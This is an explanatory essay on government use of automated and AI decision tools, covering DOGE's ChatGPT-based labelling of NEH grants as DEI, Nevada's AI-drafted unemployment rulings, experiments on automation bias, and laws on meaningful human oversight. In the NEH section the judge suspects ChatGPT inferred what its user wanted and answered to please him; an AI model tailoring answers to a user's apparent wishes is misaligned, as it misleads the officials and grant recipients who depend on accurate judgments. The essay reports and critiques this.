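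In April 2025 more than 1,400 recipients lost grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

1. NEH staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding all three. The ratings had nothing to do with the quality of the work.
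2. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience of grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".
3. Fox then turned to grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications.
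4. Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales.
5. On 1 April, McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. He added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.
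6. Fox sent out the termination notices from an email address outside the agency. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

Experts at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had no part in the decision after supplying their ratings. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told one recipient that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of Albany's oldest building, a house from the Dutch colonial period, because the work would celebrate its architecture and culture. It answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws because this "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost anything about people can be said to relate "at all" to diversity or inclusion.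 The required format made the problem worse because a language model writes its reply in order. Unless it reasons through the question beforehand, as some models do, it writes the explanation after "Yes" to fit the answer it has already given.

### How much ChatGPT decided

When ChatGPT answered that a grant was related to DEI, its answer was effectively final. Cavanaugh testified that such a grant couldn't be on the list of grants to keep. The government couldn't name one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

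A "no" from ChatGPT on whether a grant involved DEI affected the outcome much less than a "yes". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and 1,057 of the terminated grants had a DEI label, which leaves roughly 400 that DOGE marked for cancellation without one. McMahon found that DOGE picked these because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Most of the grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI would therefore probably have been cancelled anyway, and its main contribution may have been to supply a reason for each.

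A more careful check by Fox might not have saved many of the grants either. One terminated grant was for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Questioned under oath, Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the film was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned "marginalized female voices". McDonald disagreed with several of the labels when lawyers showed them to him. He had the legal authority to act on his view, but in practice he had surrendered it to two other people, who then used ChatGPT's answers to support their decisions. In Arkansas and Australia, by contrast, officials lost the power to overrule a formula.

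### The lawsuits and the government's defence

The government maintained, and McDonald testified, that he had made the final decision. The government said the terminations lawfully carried out the president's orders, rewarded merit and reduced waste. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". The government also argued that if the labels discriminated against particular viewpoints, that was ChatGPT's doing.

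McMahon rejected all of this. In her view, the labels were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McDonald's email contradicted his later testimony. On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to decide on them.

The judge had much less evidence a year earlier. Scholarly associations and authors sued in May 2025, and in July she suspended the terminations on free speech grounds, but at that point she thought the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record, all from the NEH, and none showed that AI had been used. She ordered a proper search in December, and about 3,700 more documents followed in January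 2026. Lawyers questioned Cavanaugh and Fox under oath that month, according to the list of evidence published by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs. Anyone relying on the termination notices would have believed that the acting chairman had made the decision.

The May ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations but doesn't order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still ongoing in August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

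The complaint in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026) alleges, citing current and former employees, that Cavanaugh and Fox went on to demand mass layoffs and that the NEH sent notices to roughly 75% of its workforce. In 2025, McMahon dismissed the claims about staff cuts without deciding whether they were true.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada has been much slower to start using a language model. In 2024 its unemployment agency had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency had too few referees, the officials who hear and decide these appeals.

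Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the new process. The agency holds a hearing by video and feeds a transcript to the model, which compares it with the law and relevant past cases, then recommends a decision. A referee verifies the findings and legal references. The system runs on Vertex AI, the Google platform that Michigan's food-aid tool also uses. Before it writes, it retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, a method that Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* calls *retrieval-augmented generation*. Working from real legal texts should lead the model to invent fewer rules, but it can still misunderstand what a witness said.

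Nevada expected an AI system to cut the time for a ruling on an unemployment appeal from three hours to five minutes, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). The state tested the system on cases of varying complexity, and the results delayed the launch. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* attributes the delay to disappointing accuracy. In March 2026 the agency planned to start using the system within weeks and had spent about $1.1 million of an expected $2.6 million, according to a reprint of that report in Carson Now. An opinion article, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, says the agency has since introduced the tool and that claimants can't opt out. No figures are known for how often its drafts are wrong or how often referees change them.

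### Five minutes to check a ruling

Some people worried from the start that reviewers would give cases only "a perfunctory glance", as Fortune (2024) put it. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reported an expert's warning that Nevada would save as much time as it hoped only if the reviews were very cursory.

Once software writes the draft, staff spend nearly all the remaining time checking it. The agency can therefore reach its target only by keeping the check short, and if it later wants to save more time, it has little else to cut. The table applies Nevada's estimates to 10,000 appeals, excluding hearings, and adds a 35-minute review for comparison.

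| Referee's time per ruling | Time saved per ruling | Total for 10,000 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, writing it herself | None | 30,000 hours |
| 35 minutes, checking a draft | 2 hours 25 minutes | 5,833 hours |
| 5 minutes, checking a draft | 2 hours 55 minutes | 833 hours |

A 35-minute review would still deliver 83% of the promised saving, so Nevada can avoid a backlog without making reviews cursory. But an agency that hires only enough referees for five-minute reviews can't later allow 35 minutes, because that would take seven times as many hours. Robodebt's planners put themselves in a similar position when they promised savings that depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

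A referee can accept a draft in five minutes, but if she thinks it's fundamentally wrong, writing her own ruling takes three hours. Officials using the Home Office's case-selection tool must explain why they reject a recommendation. In Nevada, the extra time would discourage referees from rejecting a draft even without such a rule.

A Nevada referee who held the hearing herself has an advantage over most of the checkers in these cases, because she has heard the witnesses and may notice at once that the draft ruling leaves out something important. She may miss the omission if the hearing was weeks ago or she has heard 30 similar cases since. Writing the ruling herself would force her to find the evidence for each point, but she can approve a well-written draft without doing so.

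### What language models change

A lawyer could have found the fault in Robodebt by reading one line of its rules, but reading the VA tool's instructions isn't enough to tell which contracts it will spare. Lavingia put a version of the code online, including the instructions, in late March 2025, and contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts. He couldn't have given them a definite answer, because the prompt's exemption for "direct patient care" depends on how the model interprets that phrase each time. Fox likewise testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI.

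The only way to find out what rule, if any, such a tool applies is to study its answers. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of talks about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which West Texas veterans discuss war literature. McMahon concluded, mainly from the written rationales and Fox's testimony, that the mention of an ethnic group was often enough to produce a yes. Such study is harder with a language model than with a conventional formula. Researchers in Allegheny County could recalculate the scores that families should have had, but a language model can answer the same question differently on another day, and its maker may have replaced it by then.

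Language models also give a fluent reason for every answer. Polish clerks had to write a justification when they overruled the computer, so an agency could assume that someone had thought about the case for at least as long as the writing took. A language model can produce 1,000 justifications without anyone reading a file. The explanation for cancelling the ceiling-lift contract read much like the others, although the model had found no information about the contract.

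Written reasons can still help a checker. McDonald could tell from the rationales alone that some grants had nothing to do with DEI, which a score alone wouldn't have shown him. The rationales later became evidence against the government, because hundreds of them cited a grant's focus on a particular race, sex or religion and gave no other reason for labelling it DEI. Even a made-up reason is easier to challenge than no reason, if someone with the power to act reads it.

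Agencies also now put these tools to use faster. Michigan hired its consultants in 2010 and switched on its fraud system in 2013. Australia worked on its home care tool for about five years. These long preparations gave officials time to object and left documents for investigators, though they didn't prevent bad decisions. Lavingia built the VA's tool in two days, using a model the agency was already paying for. At the NEH, most of the termination notices went out within three weeks of DOGE's first meeting.

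Using language models does not require this haste, as Nevada's long delay shows. A basic test would have been quick, and Fox already had the data for one. NEH staff had rated the grants before he opened ChatGPT, so each "yes" from ChatGPT on a grant they had marked "not applicable" conflicted with the judgment of people who knew the agency's work. Someone testing the tool would have taken a sample of those grants and asked the staff which answer was right, but DOGE put the grants on the cancellation list.

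## Experiments on how people check machine advice

Experiments can show what an official would have decided without the software, which an agency's records seldom do. Researchers can give the advice to some people and not others, or make it wrong on purpose.

A 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick contributed much to the idea of automation bias. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations when the gauges, which were always right, contradicted them. Volunteers without the computer monitored the gauges better.

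### Dutch civil servants and the teacher's file

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

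In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so by this test there was no automation bias. But people may still have trusted advice from both sources too much, which would also make the two groups look the same.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. A tool that makes equally many mistakes about two groups could therefore harm one group more, because the people checking it correct fewer of the mistakes about that group.

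The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't favour the algorithm over the expert either, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public for other reasons. If the scandal did cause the difference, its effect may wear off.

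### Professionals with a tool they knew was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

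Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, as if they were hiring or lending. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair kind and a third the generic kind. The researchers told the group with the generic kind that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade.

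The professionals followed the generic tool, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women over men. The fair tool removed that preference, while the generic tool turned it into discrimination against women. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The tool reversed the direction of the gender bias even though the professionals followed it only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An agency could cite the other 45% as proof that its staff think for themselves, despite the tool's effect on the bias.

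The professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic tool. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, not for avoiding discrimination, and most would have earned more by always following either kind of AI. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override AI and for feedback on whether its advice had been right.

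### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

Neither of these experiments varied how often the advice was right. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) did, in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for SNAP, the federal food-aid program, but don't decide who gets benefits.

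Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that government staff make. A control group of 31 got no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test beforehand, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

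| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but the average doesn't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. To examine that, Gosciak and colleagues used the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Correct with no advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
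|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | Under 30% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, most caseworkers knew the answer, and a wrong suggestion talked many of them out of it. The table also gives a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it does more good than harm. If it is right in a share *p* of easy questions, and caseworkers get 30% right when it is wrong, they do as well as they would alone when:

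- 85*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 75
- 55*p* = 45
- *p* = 82%

The same calculation for hard questions gives about 16%. So a chatbot that is right half the time would help with hard questions and do harm on easy ones. These thresholds are approximate, especially the first, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. They also assume that caseworkers react the same way to good and bad chatbots.

That assumption fits the results. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Someone who follows 70% of the advice regardless of its quality will trust a bad tool too much and a perfect one too little.

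Gosciak and colleagues stress the second problem, which they call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with a perfect chatbot could have scored 100% by copying it, but they couldn't know it was perfect, so some doubt was sensible. Real chatbots are less accurate. The one the researchers' partner built for these caseworkers scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions. The leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5, scores about 77% on a different set of food-aid questions.

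The experiment also made checking harder than it would be at work, because the researchers asked people not to use Google or other tools. They had to check each suggestion from memory. At work, a caseworker could open the policy manual if she had time and thought it necessary. The worry is that she might not think it necessary, since the caseworkers in the experiment could rarely tell when a suggestion was wrong.

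### How a risk score changes the decision

A risk score can affect how much people care about risk, as well as how they estimate it. It is supposed to help a judge with the estimate and leave her to decide how much risk to accept, as Kentucky's judges did.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail or government loans. In the bail task, seeing a risk score made people react more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These shifts counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions, but an agency that measured only whether its officials' predictions improved would count the tool as a success.

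Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* found, in an earlier online experiment on bail, that people who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

A judge may be harder to sway than members of the public, who have no experience of setting bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment in which a real judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. This had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which is consistent with what happened in Kentucky, where judges went back to their old habits within a few years.

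### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to include explanations with the software's advice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) tested this with eight American state judges. Alongside a pretrial risk score, they saw how it would have changed if the facts had been slightly different, such as if the defendant had a shorter record. At first the judges mistook these hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them, reasonably, because their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them. A think-aloud study of eight judges can't provide an effect size, but it did reveal a problem that the designers of such explanations could easily miss.

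Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people advice on changing the ingredients of a meal, some of it wrong. Some people had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, so an agency that chose its software by staff preference would probably reject them.

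Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a risk score, including adding an explanation and asking participants for their own prediction first. Some improved participants' performance, but none enabled them to judge how accurate the score was or to rely on it more when it was more accurate.

If government officials decided each case before seeing the software's answer, the agency would also have a record of their initial judgments. It could then count how often they changed their minds and check whether they were right to. The agency could save time by requiring this only in a random sample of cases, as it could with written reasons for accepting a recommendation, though that would do less to keep officials in practice.

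A smaller obstacle may reduce people's reliance on machine advice. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), researchers made people click an extra button to see a language model's answer on some topics. People asked for the answer less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. The button also changed how often they asked on topics without it, which the researchers had not intended.

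Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a version of planted errors on 24 people running a simulated process plant with advice from a computer. Those who had experienced rare computer failures in training checked later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Because the failures came during training, the experiment doesn't show whether an agency would have to keep planting errors for the effect to last.

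People can also be made to think about their own prejudices. In an American hiring experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations.

None of these experiments tested a limit on caseloads, which may be the remedy officials need most. The closest evidence comes from a trial designed to test something else.

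### Eight adjudicators in Colorado

At Colorado's unemployment agency, adjudicators decide whether people who left their jobs qualify for benefits. When the worker and the employer disagree, or leave something out, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a language model that suggests topics and drafts these questions, then tested it with eight adjudicators on old claims. Each adjudicator worked with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Members of the agency's quality team compared the results without knowing who or what had written them.

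All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. It saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the quality team saw no clear difference in the results. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8. They still edited its drafts, and on complicated claims the editing used up the time the drafting had saved.

The quality team also compared the trial questionnaires with those the agency had sent when the claims first came in. It preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the old questionnaires in 31%. But it also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the old ones, by 56% to 26%, so the first result doesn't show that the model writes better questionnaires than adjudicators do.

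So the adjudicators did much better than the old questionnaires without help from the model. They had no backlog, and the trial's software put the relevant facts in one place. They may also have been better than average, since the agency didn't choose them at random, or have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. The trial can't separate these explanations. If the lack of a backlog was the main one, more staff and a clearer screen might have achieved much of what the agency wanted from AI.

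Magesh and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that the model would probably improve quality when caseloads are high and many staff are new. Some evidence comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the tool and equally good with it. But this is a sample of only two, and rushed beginners are also the least likely to notice a bad draft.

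### Short tasks and years of routine

Nearly all of these experiments are short, whereas an official may check the same tool's output for five years. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, which had 45 questions, caseworkers spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, with or without a chatbot, and 37% of them failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

Wrong advice is also far more common in some experiments than it would be in an office. The worst chatbot in Los Angeles was wrong on 21 of 45 questions. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, an official who handles 20 cases a day will meet an error about every two weeks, and each week without one gives her another reason to stop checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports signs of this among 181 professional recruiters. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less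 accurately than those with the worse one. The Los Angeles caseworkers did better with better chatbots, but they couldn't tell which kind they had, so they had no reason to check a good one less. An official who has used a good tool for a year probably knows it's good, and so does have a reason to check it less.

The Los Angeles chatbot also went through a 14-week pilot in real offices, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use it less as time passed. They were free to stop using it, unlike clerks in Polish job centres, where the law required a profile for everyone who registered.

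The experiments also left out most of the pressures that discouraged officials in Poland and at the Home Office from disagreeing. Participants could reject the advice without writing a justification, facing a supervisor or missing a target, so they were probably more independent than officials are. On the other hand, officials deal with real people, and many can open the file or phone someone, as Allegheny County's screeners did when they noticed that families had the wrong scores. Experiments in which a few hundred volunteers answer questions for an hour can't show which of these differences matters more.

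## How the law decides whether a human or a machine made the decision

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if no human played a real part, so courts and regulators have to determine how much a person must do before the decision counts as theirs. Their answers differ, so a procedure that is legal in one country can be illegal in another.

Suppose software scores a man's benefit claim 82 out of 100 for likely fraud. An official can open his file with one click and has the legal power to reject the score. She looks at the screen for ten seconds and presses "approve" without opening the file, and his payments stop.

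### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main personal-data law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefits office would normally need the last of these exceptions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

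The word "solely" seems to give an agency a reason to put a person at the end of the process and change nothing else. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

A Dutch case about Uber shows what evidence of human involvement a court may want. Four drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human intervention, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

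The official in the benefits office has the authority and the information, but she used neither. Her office would struggle to show that she intervened meaningfully. Computer logs showing that she opens other files and rejects some scores would help a little, but they wouldn't show that she considered this man's claim.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so the time a person then spends reviewing the score may be irrelevant. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a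 poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, someone like OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank wouldn't have the details.

If the official's office stops payments in almost every case with a high score, the fraud score could be the decision even if she spent five minutes on each. This is uncertain because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations, and it's less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both produces the score and acts on it. The judges also gave no figure for "strongly". In early statistics, Polish job centre clerks accepted more than 99% of the computer's profiles, much as the banks followed their scores. But an official who studies every file and usually ends up agreeing with the score isn't drawing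 on it strongly, and her office could have the same acceptance rate as one where officials simply follow the score.

The EU is now revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's working paper *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. It adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their position in October. The European Parliament was still discussing the changes in November.

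The contract rule would make little difference to a benefits office, which relies on legislation. Another European Commission proposal could matter more, because it would let organisations resist requests for personal data made for purposes such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Turki reports that Uber drivers obtained important evidence through such requests. A claimant who wants to know whether anyone opened his file might have to make the same kind of request.

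### The AI Act's oversight rule

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through software design. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and migration authorities are exempt from this requirement where it is disproportionate under the law.

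The official's quick approval wouldn't by itself breach Article 14. The software could warn her about over-reliance, explain the score and offer a "reject" button, and she could ignore all three. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to do it. But Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on the companies supplying AI doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The supplier can't reduce the caseload that leaves her ten seconds to read its warning.

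None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as public benefits, policing and migration to 2 December 2027. For a system already in use by then, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The office could therefore keep using an existing tool for more than three years before Article 14 applied to it.

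The Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so some tools may never come under it. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

### What Britain relaxed

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. A fraud score is profiling, so relying on one counts against finding that the official was meaningfully involved. As Green notes, the data protection regulator wrote in 2020 that a decision remains automated even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The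 official's click therefore probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

Before the Act, the office would have needed one of the three exceptions. Now the strict prohibition mainly covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An agency can let software make most other decisions if the agency has a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask.

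So if the score uses no sensitive data, the office may do better to admit that the software decided. It would owe the man those safeguards, but it wouldn't have to defend the ten seconds. He would get a proper human review only after losing his money, and only if he asked. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test easier to meet.

### Canada's impact levels

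Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so it applies without proof that an official merely approved the software's output. The department answers a questionnaire about the tool, and the resulting score puts the tool in one of four levels.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected effect on people | Human role |
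|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none | None required |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, probably reversible | None required |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, hard to reverse | A human intervenes at set points and makes the final decision |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, irreversible | The same as level III |

If the department rated the fraud tool at level II, the directive wouldn't require the official to be involved. At level III it would, but her click might be enough to satisfy it. The wording that Green quotes, "the final decision must be made by a human", doesn't specify how much thought the human must give the decision.

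The level therefore matters more than her conduct, and the department largely sets the level itself when it fills in the questionnaire. A tool's score also falls if the department takes enough precautions against harm, so a tool just inside level III could drop to level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. That might be a good trade if the precautions include serious testing, since a ten-second human check protects people very little.

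### The American memorandum

The United States has no general federal statute that separates human decisions from automated ones. The nearest equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The fraud score would probably qualify, because the official looked at nothing else.

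An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the requirements in place.

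*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. Agencies classify their own tools, so this figure doesn't show how many uses should be classed as high-impact, or how many of the 445 meet the requirements. The memorandum also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it might not cover a federal version of Michigan's fraud system, just as the AI Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt.

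If an agency breaks the memorandum, that is a matter between it and the White House. The man whose payments stopped would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing that claimants invoked in Michigan.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In Australia, a lack of human thought can work against the person affected. In 2014 the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying he could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. An official had entered some details into a template without seeing the letter it would produce.

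In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges ruled that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. They held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion by thinking about it and then to express that conclusion. Nobody had thought about the interest, so the letter didn't bind the tax office. The third judge disagreed, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now make them.

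The official who approved the fraud score probably made a decision by this test, since she looked at the score and concluded that the payments should stop. If the software had acted alone, EU law would have given the man more protection, but under the reasoning in Pintarich he might have had no decision to challenge. Australian statutes often avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as social security law does. Under such a statute, the man could appeal, but the agency could also remove the official without changing anything in law.

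The Robodebt inquiry recommended a legal framework and an audit body, and the government agreed to consider both, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. According to Kate Chaney, the government had made no progress on the framework by 2026. Meanwhile, it had made its aged care algorithm binding on assessors.

A smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by Australia's privacy law, including federal agencies, must then disclose in their privacy policies any use of personal information in programs that make, or contribute substantially and directly to, decisions with significant effects on people. This covers advisory tools like the fraud score, and avoids arguments about whether the human's involvement was meaningful. But the man won't learn from a privacy policy that software scored his claim.

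### How eCAT shapes what a court sees

A court usually judges an official's decision from the written record, and software sometimes produces part of that record. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first assess disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. According to *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), the program takes the examiner through a five-step test, with questions to answer and fields to fill in. It then generates a standardised explanation, which becomes the agency's official reasons for the decision and a key part of the record that judges later review.

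A regulation sets the five steps, but eCAT determines the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. If the screens have no place for a lawful line of reasoning, it won't appear in the explanation. A judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it, never thought of it or had no way to enter it.

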